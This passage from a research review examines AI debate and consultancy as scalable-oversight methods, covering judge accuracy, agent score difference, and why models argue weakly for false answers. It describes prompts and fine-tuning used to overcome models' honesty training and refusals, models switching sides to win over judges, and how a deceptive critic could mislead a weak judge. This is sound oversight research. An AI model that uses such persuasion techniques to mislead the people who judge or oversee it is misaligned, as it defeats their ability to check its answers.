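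They also estimate how well a chain of models could supervise a much stronger one, with each trusted model overseeing the next. When the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. Elasky and colleagues cite debate's rate as the highest of the four. But a judge in a debate can be right half the time by guessing, whereas random players in the other games almost never win. Debate's rate is therefore barely better than chance and is little evidence of its strength as a form of oversight.

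Like the other studies, this one is limited on the false side because Engels and colleagues produced deceptive behaviour only by prompting. They note that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic. They left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of one game because it refused too often to play an AI trying to escape human control.

### The agent score difference

Most of these studies evaluate debate by whether judges are more accurate with it than with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong test. A judge in a debate always hears the case for the truth, while in a consultancy with randomly assigned answers, half the time the judge hears only the case for a false answer. The higher accuracy in debate is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about which method gives a model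 more reason to be honest.

Letting the consultant choose its answer does not solve the problem. If the model is usually truthful, a judge who believes everything it says will be highly accurate but provide no oversight. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Accuracy here mostly reflects the model's existing honesty, which a future model might lack.

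Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The score rises as honesty becomes more persuasive relative to lying, and it is negative when lying is more persuasive.

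The measure works for both debate and consultancy, but it depends on how persuasively the model argues for a false answer. Michael and colleagues' results can illustrate this if the share of judges who were convinced is used in place of the judges' probabilities. The 88% in the table is inferred from the 74% overall accuracy, assuming that half the human consultants were defending the wrong answer.

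| Setting | Judges convinced of the true answer | Judges convinced of the false answer | Approximate ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 16% | 1.66 |
| Consultancy with people | 88% | 40% | 0.79 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 22% | 1.27 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.74 |

With people, debate gives honesty a much larger advantage than consultancy does. With GPT-4, consultancy gives honesty the larger advantage and gets the highest score of the four setups, because GPT-4 rarely persuaded anyone of a false answer. Training a consultant to convince judges would reward it for getting better at this, so the score is weak evidence about consultancy as a training method.

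Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their benchmark assumes that current models can simulate honest and dishonest behaviour "reasonably well" when told to. In their small experiment on 100 school mathematics problems, the debaters could use a calculator but the judge, GPT-4o mini, could not. Debate had the highest agent score difference of the methods they tested, and consultancy scored below a judge working alone. As in Khan and colleagues' study, honesty had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive, but it is again unclear whether the false side argued as well as it could.

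### Why the gap cannot be split

In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being scored. The probabilities then do add up to 1, and the agent score difference becomes

log(p / (1 − p)),

where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer. This is the log-odds of the simple model described earlier, in which the truth advantage *t* and the false-side handicap *h* add together. Judge accuracy, the Elo gap between the sides and the agent score difference are therefore three ways of expressing *t* + *h*.

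Separating the parts of this total requires changing the debaters' willingness or skill while keeping the questions and judges the same. Running more debates only makes the estimate of the total more precise. Swapping the debaters' answers doesn't separate the parts either, because whichever copy has the false answer still argues against its training.

Michael and colleagues' comparison of people with GPT-4 comes closest to this. If the people had no handicap on the false side, their truth advantage was about 1.66, larger than GPT-4's total of 1.27. On these stories, prompted GPT-4 debates may therefore have understated how accurate judges would be with skilled debaters willing to argue either side. The support for this is weak, because judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debates with people (84%) and with GPT-4 (78%), and people differed from GPT-4 in skill as well as willingness.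 The people also had not practised against these judges for long enough to find every lie that might work.

A cleaner comparison would use two versions of the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless. This would change the debaters' willingness to defend a false answer while leaving their general ability about the same. A helpful-only model could still lack practice at arguing for falsehoods, so using one might remove only part of the handicap.

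## How models argue for an answer they think is false

Experimenters can't tell from verdicts and ratings whether a debater was reluctant or just had a weak case, but they sometimes can from transcripts. A model assigned the false side may refuse to write anything, or concede partway through. It may hint that its answer is wrong, or defend it so vaguely that the judge has little to believe. Refusals and open concessions are easy to spot, but vague arguments are harder to diagnose because a capable model that holds back can write much the same paragraph as one that is willing to argue but has a bad case.

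Here, a model "thinks" an answer is false if it gives a different answer when simply asked the question.

### Refusals and concessions

Khan and colleagues call concessions and similar lapses self-defeating behaviour, and this problem influenced their choice of questions. They recommend QuALITY partly because its long stories contain many quotations that make the best distractor look true, so a debater can argue for it without inventing anything. They found other question sets less suitable, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. On MMLU, a debater assigned the wrong answer often had to construct a faulty solution, and would then concede or point out the subtle error it had introduced.

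This behaviour has two causes. A wrong answer in mathematics has no valid proof, so some of the weakness comes from the truth advantage and would remain after training. Announcing the error shows unwillingness, since a debater trying to win would leave the judge to find it. Khan and colleagues were not surprised, because reinforcement learning from human feedback promotes honesty. The problem they noticed on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was lack of skill, because the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive argument.

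Denise Mester, in *Arguing for the Truth?*, saw similar behaviour in a small study that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 questions. In algebra, college mathematics and physics, debaters switched answers midway, sometimes to one that was not among the options. Some debaters with the wrong answer admitted their mistake and suggested working out the correct answer with their opponent. Claude once wrote a note to the human evaluator in which it acknowledged its instruction to hold its position, but added that "as a mathematician, I must acknowledge when a mathematical argument is definitively incorrect".

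Mester suspects that the assigned roles encouraged this. The prompts assigned the debaters the role of subject expert on the exam questions and skilled debater on the general-knowledge questions. Both models won more often when arguing for the correct answer, but the difference ranged from 19 percentage points for Gemini on the exam questions to 0.3 points for Claude on general knowledge. Because the subject and the role changed together, either could explain this variation, and with 25 questions of each kind the differences are rough estimates.

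Khan and colleagues found that debaters conceded more often when they revised their drafts in response to a second model's criticism. A debater with the false answer sometimes conceded after receiving criticism it could not meet, such as a demand for evidence the story did not contain. Small edits to the prompts could add concessions on 2% to 3% of all questions, especially in consultancy. Concessions were less common when the prompt repeated the assigned answer, forbade conceding, and let the debater ignore any criticism that would damage its case. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument, and the experimenters then used the unrevised draft.

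Khan and colleagues warn against choosing debaters by judge accuracy for this reason. A debater that always gives up on the false side produces a judge who is right 100% of the time, and the protocol is useless on any question where the debater does not know the answer. The effect of occasional concessions is simple to calculate. Suppose the false side concedes in a share *c* of debates, the judge always picks the true answer in those, and the judge's accuracy in the rest is *a*. Then

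observed accuracy = c + (1 − c)a.

If *a* is 70%, concessions in 3% of debates raise the observed figure only to about 71%, while concessions in 30% of debates raise it to 79%. Khan and colleagues found that model judges' accuracy rose from 48% without a debate to 76% with one. For concessions to explain all of that improvement, the false side would have had to concede in about 54% of debates. But they describe self-defeating behaviour on QuALITY as rare, so open concessions explain little of their result, although debaters may still have held back in ways that are harder to see.

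### Prompts that keep the debater on its side

Most experimenters try to overcome models' reluctance to argue for false answers by instructing them to do so. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), the prompt tells each debater to argue for its answer "regardless of whether or not you think it is true" and warns that anything less than its best effort would invalidate the experiment. Such a prompt in effect uses the model's training to be helpful to counter its training to be honest.

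Khan and colleagues could not stop self-defeating behaviour on the mathematical and exam questions this way. They also found that some wording that worked with Claude models failed with GPT models. They advise against telling a debater that its answer is wrong or that it should deceive the judge, because this makes current chat models more likely to give up. In real use, people also wouldn't know which debater to tell, because they wouldn't know which answer was wrong.

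Sorkin (2024), in *AI Debate Stability*, did tell the model that its answer was wrong, and got better results. The project used GPT-4 on the abstract algebra questions in MMLU. With standard prompts, self-defeating behaviour was the default outcome, even when the instructions told the model not to deviate from its assigned answer. Sorkin then split the task into four stages:

1. The model answers the question as well as it can.
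2. It receives the wrong answer, labelled as wrong, and lists mistakes that could have led to it.
3. It picks one mistake and works out exactly how it would produce that answer.
4. It writes out the whole faulty solution in the manner of a confident student.

Sorkin reports that this almost eliminated self-defeating behaviour, though the write-up gives no rates and covers only one model and one subject. The result suggests that GPT-4 could write a wrong solution without flagging the error, and that the wording of the earlier prompt had interfered. That points to unwillingness more than to lack of skill. Imitating a student's mistake may also conflict less with honesty training than deceiving a judge does.

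The method has a narrow use, however, because it needs an answer key and produces a solution rather than a reply to an opponent who has found the flaw. Sorkin did not test whether judges believed the solutions. Staged prompting removed the visible sign of the false-side handicap, but it may have reduced the handicap itself by less.

### Removing the honesty training

Khan and colleagues expected helpful-only models to debate better on these question sets. Kenton and colleagues later suggested testing such models, but neither group ran the comparison. If honesty training weakens arguments for false answers, a helpful-only debater should win more often when assigned them, and judge accuracy should fall. If accuracy barely changes, most of the gap comes from the truth advantage or from lack of skill.

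Further training can easily change a model's willingness to argue for a claim. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade a simulated user of a given claim, and included a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. On plainly harmful topics, the original GPT-4o refused between 9% and 39% of requests, depending on the topic, while the fine-tuned version refused at most 2%. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on harmless topics, where the original already complied.

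Willingness may therefore change quickly in a debater that is rewarded for winning. Kowal and colleagues counted attempts at persuasion but did not measure how convincing they were, so their experiment provides no evidence about skill. When Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for debate, the resulting model could not argue compellingly or follow complicated prompts.

### Do newer models still refuse?

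Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 claims in six categories. One model is asked to persuade a second, which plays a sceptical user, and other models label each message as an attempt, a refusal, or neither. Conspiracy theories are the category closest to an assigned false answer. In the 2025 results, every model complied on harmless topics. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B refused to argue for some of the conspiracy theories.

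Refusals have since become more common in some models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were new at the start of the year. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. *Reproducing FAR.AI's Study on LLMs* (Begmuratov), a partial replication, found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy claims 85% to 100% of the time.

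Refusal therefore still matters, but mainly for certain subjects and certain developers' models. It is probably rare in debates about short stories or school mathematics, but it could distort the results of debates about contested facts. Suppose the judge is right in 60% of the debates where the model doesn't refuse. If the experimenter counts each refusal as a loss for the false side, refusal rates of 15% to 20% raise the judge's measured accuracy to between 66% and 68%. Dropping those debates avoids the inflation, but leaves only the false claims the model was most willing to defend. Carro and colleagues also used Opus 4.5 as the debater in their 2026 experiments. Its refusal rate there may well have been lower, because a false claim about supersonic aircraft, one of their topics, is less dangerous than many conspiracy theories.

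High compliance does not show that a model argues as well as it can, because a vague or half-hearted argument still counts as an attempt to persuade. Kowal and colleagues' evaluator agreed with human labels on 84% of messages when deciding whether each was an attempt, but it did no better than chance when asked to rate the strength of persuasion on a 100-level scale.

Attempts also became less frequent in long conversations. Over ten turns, models drifted into side topics or began agreeing with the user. The drift was slight over the three turns that most debates last. In one sample of harmless factual topics, the evaluator found no lapses in the first turn, 8 in the second and 37 in the third, out of about 3,000 messages.

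### Arguing against a measured belief

In most debate experiments, the experimenter knows which answer is false but not which answer the debater believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the debaters' beliefs first. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, of which 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In one scenario, a scientist must decide whether to continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

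Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times. A model's most frequent answer counted as its belief. The questions were then paraphrased, and any on which at least one model's belief changed were discarded, which left 145.

The four models debated each other on all of these questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both positions against every opponent, and the judge read each debate twice, once in each order. This gave 24 judgments per question. The instructions limited each turn to about 200 words and forbade conceding.

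All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. In consultancy, too, they won more often with positions they believed, whether they had chosen the position or the experimenters had assigned it. The gap varied between models and did not follow their overall strength. In a second set of debates, where debaters took turns, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same rating when they argued for their own views. Overall, though, o3 was about 100 points ahead, because Claude lost much more when it argued against its views. An average rating can favour the model that is better at arguing against its own views, even if both are equally persuasive when sincere.

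Carro and colleagues then compared the arguments outside the debates. For each question, they paired arguments that a model had written for its own view with arguments that it had written against that view. GPT-5-chat compared each pair without being told which was which. It more often picked the arguments against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The models seemed to write better arguments against their own views, even though they persuaded the judge less often when arguing that side.

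The researchers suggest an explanation from human psychology. People find lying demanding, and their lies tend to be longer and more elaborate, which readers may mistake for quality. The researchers doubt that this applies to AI systems, and there are other reasons for doubt. The 200-word limit left little room for longer stories. Elaborate writing is not obviously clearer, and their definition of clarity rewarded unambiguous language that stayed on the issue. The explanation also does not explain the persuasion gap, since it concerns only why the losing arguments looked good.

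The judge's own opinions could account for that gap. For a given question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same position in an average of 84.5% of the simultaneous-debate judgments, whichever debater argued for it. A judge who flipped a coin would have averaged about 58%, because one side usually gets more than half of 24 flips by luck. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

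A hypothetical calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose both debaters hold the same belief, the judge shares it on 80% of the questions, and the judge picks its own preferred side 84.5% of the time regardless of the arguments. The debater arguing for the shared belief then wins

0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.155 ≈ 71%

of the time. That equals an advantage of about 150 Elo points, even though neither debater argued any better for one side than for the other. The selection of questions makes such agreement likely. The 145 that remained were those on which four chat models from three developers all had settled views, and a fifth chat model probably had settled views on many of them too.

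A model judge's starting belief can strongly affect its verdict. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote either a true or a false general belief into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions and had it judge debates about facts. After the same arguments, it was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one. However, a belief set by instructions may be harder to change than an ordinary opinion.

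If the judge's opinions explain most of the 2025 result, a shortage of arguments that could persuade this judge fits best of the three causes. The high ratings GPT-5-chat gave are evidence against a general lack of skill, although GPT-5-chat may have had its own opinions on the questions. Unwillingness may still play some part, because arguing against its beliefs hurt GPT-4o's results much more than o3's, with the same judge and questions. The judge's opinions could explain that difference only if they matched GPT-4o's beliefs more often than o3's.

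Carro and colleagues see their result as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The support is weak because the study's questions have no correct answers, so the study could not measure judge accuracy. The result concerns sincerity, which is only part of the original claim.

The debaters' prompts may also have affected the result. They described a judge whose character clashed with the debater's measured belief, but the real judge was told to be objective. When the models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own view to suit the described judge, but they rarely did so when the prompt omitted the description. A model arguing for its own view may therefore have written for the hostile judge in its prompt instead of the real one.

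### False answers that the model believes

Carro and colleagues' distinction between falsehood and insincerity also matters for ordinary debate experiments. Suppose a debater has misread the story and believes that the family is travelling to make money. If the experimenter assigns it that answer, it argues sincerely for something false, while its opponent, a copy with the same mistaken belief, has to argue insincerely for the truth. Any reluctance to argue against one's own belief then weakens the true side.

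The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiments often had to argue against the answer they would have given themselves. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the questions itself, it was right on 88% of those with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. On the remaining questions, it chose the answer that the experimenters had marked as false.

Let *b* be the cost, in log-odds, of arguing against one's own belief, and let *q* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The false side pays this cost on a share *q* of the questions, and the true side pays it on the rest. If the cost is the same on either side, unwillingness contributes on average

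qb − (1 − q)b = (2q − 1)b

to the false-side handicap.

| Questions in Kenton and colleagues' study | Model's own answer correct | Average handicap from unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| With an article hidden from the judge | 88% | 0.76*b* |
| Other text questions | 84% | 0.68*b* |
| Questions with images | 71% | 0.42*b* |

A model that is right half the time has no average handicap of this kind, however reluctant it is to argue against its beliefs. The handicap grows as the model becomes more accurate, reaching 0.2*b* at 60% correct and 0.8*b* at 90%. This may be another reason why Khan and colleagues' stronger debaters had a larger advantage with correct answers. They may have known more often which answer was correct, and so held back more consistently when assigned the false one, without being any more honest than the weaker models.

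The same distinction gives a way to limit how large *b* could be. An experimenter can ask the model every question beforehand and separate the debates in which its own answer was right from those in which it was wrong. If the truth advantage is *t*₁ in the first group and *t*₂ in the second, the judge's log-odds of picking the truth are *t*₁ + *b* and *t*₂ − *b*. Half the difference between the groups is

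b + (t₁ − t₂)/2.

The questions that a model gets wrong are usually harder, with more tempting false answers, so *t*₁ should be larger than *t*₂. Half the difference in log-odds is then an upper limit on *b*. For example, if judges were right 80% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second, the log-odds would be 1.39 and 0.20, and *b* would be at most about 0.6. The method needs no new debates, because Kenton and colleagues recorded the model's own answer to each question and used it to sort debates they had already run.

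## Experiments that let debaters choose their side

Researchers can also ask a model for its own answer beforehand and then have it defend that answer. The model then argues for something false only when it is mistaken or expects the false answer to win. Debate has done less well in these experiments than in those with assigned answers, partly because a consultant that chooses its own answer is harder to beat.

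### The complaint about consultancy

Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) introduced the objection that assigning the consultant an answer makes consultancy too weak a baseline for debate. In Roger's alternative, open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

Roger described open consultancy as a way to train a model, the consultant. The consultant picks an answer and writes a justification, a non-expert judge estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the consultant receives that estimate as its reward. After training, people take the consultant's choice as the final answer to a new question, without using a judge. Roger points out that developers already train chat models on human feedback in a very similar way. Since open consultancy is also simpler than debate, Roger thinks researchers should check that debate improves on it.

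The method does not assume that the consultant is honest. Let *c*<sub>T</sub> be how convincing the judge finds the consultant's best argument for the true answer, and *c*<sub>F</sub> the same for the false answer. A consultant that maximises its reward and knows both values picks the true answer whenever *c*<sub>T</sub> > *c*<sub>F</sub>, even if it would otherwise mislead the judge. When *c*<sub>F</sub> > *c*<sub>T</sub>, the reward favours the false answer.

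Open consultancy could even be more accurate than debate. Suppose the truth is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary widely and unpredictably. A trained consultant defends the true answer every time, because that earns more reward on average. A judge who compares two arguments in a debate is right only slightly more than half the time, because the random variation is much larger than the truth's advantage. Roger concedes that the example needs somewhat unrealistic assumptions, including that an argument is equally convincing with or without the opposing argument beside it.

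A commenter who works on scalable oversight rejected that assumption. A consultant could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational, and a judge who saw nothing else might accept it. In a debate, the judge would also see the argument that √3 is irrational and could compare the two. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought it was unclear when and on which tasks seeing both arguments starts to matter.

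### A worked example with 100 questions

In the same discussion, a researcher from the earlier consultancy experiments defended the even split between true and false answers, arguing that starting from 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from the arguments.

The share of false answers can change how much a critic improves accuracy, even when the judge's skill stays the same. Suppose a judge who hears only a consultant approves 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones, and adding a critic lowers the 40% to 20% but leaves the 80% unchanged. If the experimenter assigns the consultant 50 true answers and 50 false ones, the judge is right on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 questions without the critic and 40 + 40 = 80 with it. If the consultant chooses its answers and is wrong on only 15 questions, the judge is right on 68 + 9 = 77 without the critic and 68 + 12 = 80 with it, so the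 critic adds 3 correct judgments instead of 10.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when 50 answers are false | Correct verdicts when 15 answers are false | False answers approved, out of those 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every consultant | 50 | 85 | 15 |
| Weighs the consultant's argument | 70 | 77 | 6 |
| Weighs the consultant's argument and a critic's | 80 | 80 | 3 |

The critic halves the approval of false answers in both cases, but its lead over consultancy shrinks from 10 questions to 3. An experiment with assigned answers therefore makes debate look more useful than it would be with a consultant that is usually right. With only 15 false answers, the judge who believes everything beats both others but approves every false answer, which in training would reward the model for being wrong.

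One way to avoid this problem is to measure balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true answers that the judge approves and the share of false answers that it rejects. In this example, the three judges score 50%, 70% and 80% regardless of how many answers are false.

The example also assumes that false answers are equally convincing whether or not the consultant chose them. A consultant's own mistakes may be more convincing than falsehoods an experimenter assigns. If the judge without a critic approved 60% of those mistakes instead of 40%, it would be right on 74 questions instead of 77.

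### Choosing by sorting old transcripts

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate in 2024 using arguments they had already generated. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they labelled the debater with the matching answer the protagonist and the other debater the antagonist. The antagonist was still defending an answer that it would not have given.

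The model therefore followed the same instructions to defend an assigned answer and never chose a side. The experimenters sorted the transcripts afterwards. Open debate uses the same transcripts as assigned-side debate, so the judge's overall accuracy is essentially the same. Accuracy changes in consultancy, where sorting removes most of the cases in which the consultant defended a false answer.

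Debate beat consultancy on every task when answers were assigned, but it lost this advantage when debaters and consultants could choose their side. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. Soon after publication, Kenton and colleagues revised these results to fix an error. The correction mainly raised judges' accuracy in open consultancy.

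The results look different when the model's right and wrong choices are counted separately. In open consultancy, judges agreed with the consultant very often, and about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

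Overall accuracy hides this improvement because the model was usually right. On the text questions without a hidden article, for example, it made more than five right choices for every wrong one, so the judge had to gain more than five percentage points on the wrong choices to offset each point it lost on the right ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that noticing wrong choices is perhaps the most important thing for a weak judge to do in training, and by that standard open debate did better.

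### Mistakes fall on harder questions

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with assigned consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant argued for a correct answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it argued for a wrong one. The suggested reason is a selection effect: an experimenter assigns false answers on easy and hard questions alike, whereas a model chooses them mainly on hard ones.

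The first half of that comparison was almost certain to come out as it did. On the text questions without a hidden article, the correct-side transcripts in open consultancy are 84% of those in assigned consultancy, so the two sets are nearly the same. The wrong-side transcripts are only the remaining 16%. With 128 questions per task, the results for wrong choices come from about 46 questions with a hidden article, 102 other text questions and 37 questions with images.

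Besides difficulty, the model's belief in its answer may matter. In the assigned consultancies, it usually disbelieved the false answer it was defending, while in open consultancy it believed every answer it defended. If disbelief weakens its arguments, the model should fool judges more often in open consultancy, even on equally hard questions. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to match the questions on difficulty, for example by how often other models get them wrong.

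Open debate has a related problem because the antagonist always argues against its own belief. An antagonist more willing to do so might catch more of the protagonist's mistakes, but it would also mislead the judge more often about correct answers.

### Choosing an answer in order to win

A model's direct answer to a question may differ from the answer it would defend when trying to persuade someone. Responding to the 2024 results, Roger described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, but said it cannot catch the model's own mistakes. Roger most wanted to know what happens when training rewards a consultant for being as convincing as possible. The consultant might keep defending what it believes, or it might learn to defend answers it thinks are wrong because they are more persuasive.

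Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that prompted models already switch sides to suit a judge when arguing about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

Letting debaters choose their side removes the experimenter's pressure to argue for a false answer, but a debater that is trying to win may still have reason to argue for an answer it doesn't believe.

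### When both debaters choose

If both debaters are free to choose, they often choose the same answer. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments in which two copies of a model each wrote their own solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle, then argued about them. A weaker model judged the debate and could approve both solutions, one, or neither. With GPT-5-mini as the debater, both solutions were correct in 82% of the programming rounds. The judge therefore had to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one in at most 18% of those rounds.

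Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy under 16 combinations of model, task and format. Judges were less accurate with debate in 11, about equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. The largest gap came in programming rounds where both of GPT-5-mini's solutions were wrong. In these rounds, 11% of judges' verdicts were right after a debate and 62% after two separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. An assigned-side debate cannot reveal this failure, because one of its two answers is always true.

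The 11% figure is doubtful, however. Elasky and colleagues later blamed faults in the programming benchmark for the judge approving too many wrong solutions. One task described a series of dates that included both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote solutions that gave ten entries and the judge approved them, but the test marked the solutions wrong, so the judge's approval counted as an error. A review found at least one problem in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. Faulty tests are probably especially common among the tasks that two capable attempts both "fail", which is where debate did worst.

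Another weakness of the two-proposer format was that debaters had little reason to examine each other's solutions if the judge scored each debater only on its own, and the researchers gave the format up. The researcher who defended the even split to Roger had suggested that a model could instead create disagreement by defending the answer it considers most likely to win against the next most likely one. That gives the judge something to decide, but a debater again has to defend its second choice.

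### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues replaced the second proposer with a critic, which reads the solution and commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it. Proposer and critic then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer explains the same solution and nobody responds. Neither format requires a participant to defend an answer that it rejects.

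The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The table gives gains in macro-F1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the solution.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked the solution: consultancy, then debate |
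|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairings, debate cut the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. It barely changed how often the judge rejected correct ones.

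The size of debate's gain over consultancy depends on the judge's instructions. The main prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example themselves. In consultancy, where there is no critic, this seems to have led the Qwen3.5-35B judge to overrule correct solutions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's consultancy score and cut debate's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller gain as the more robust estimate. Even when the consultant chooses its own answers, consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline if the prompt makes the judge less accurate.

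### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic has a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge can when it sees only the solution, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

A judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict where debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and benefited from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, but debate helped in only three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at classifying solutions.

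The best evidence for the first requirement comes from a test that changed only the judge. When Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had served as proposer and critic, judged the same programming transcripts, the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Most of the original gain came from the critic making up for an ability that the weaker judge lacked.

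Evidence for the second requirement is less convincing. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, which could mean that the judge checked the critic's claims or simply followed them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must come from selection, since the problems critics get wrong are also harder. But the researchers suspect that judges largely accepted the critic's verdict without checking it. If so, the gains depended on the critic being honest, because a deceptive critic could have misled the judge.

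Five pairings are too few to establish the condition as a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Both requirements were met in three pairings and neither was met in the other two, so the results cannot show whether either one alone would be enough. The pairings also don't separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in capability.

The June post added mathematics problems, and on these the gpt-oss pairing did score higher in debate (74.6) than in consultancy (68.2). But its judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution, with no speeches. The consultant's explanations had lowered the judge's score, and debate only brought it back to about the level it reached with the solution alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate scored 15.5 points above consultancy but only 4.9 above the solution alone.

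### A debater or a grading aid?

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of human debaters, commented on the post by Elasky and colleagues and questioned whether the protocol was debate, because a critic that may agree is not an adversary. He said it sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra assistance. He accepted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial case.

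Michael also worried that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split between approval and rejection. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate might score higher even if the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, and the gains in the three successful pairings were still between 13.1 and 14.3 points, which largely answers this objection.

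Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol is not adversarial. They describe it as a mixed-sum game, in which the two models' interests conflict only some of the time, and they plan to train models in both this game and a zero-sum one. In their proposed reward scheme, one model gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither gains or loses if they are right.

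The scheme gives the critic a reason to look for faults, but in the experiments so far the critic was prompted but not trained. When it erred, it mostly approved wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles, and seldom invented faults in correct ones. The judges therefore rarely had to reject the kind of false objection that a critic would raise if training rewarded it each time it persuaded a judge to reject a solution.

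## Selecting the most persuasive arguments as a stand-in for training

Best-of-N selection lets an experimenter reward persuasion without changing the debater's weights. The debater writes several arguments for the same answer, a scoring model rates them, and only the highest-scoring one goes into the debate. If selection affects the judge as training would, researchers can use it to test a debate protocol before they pay for a training run.

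### What selection can and cannot bring out

Suppose an experimenter collects a pool of N arguments and ranks them from 1, the least persuasive, to N, the most persuasive. Best-of-*n* draws *n* arguments from the pool at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The probability that it keeps the argument of rank *r* is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

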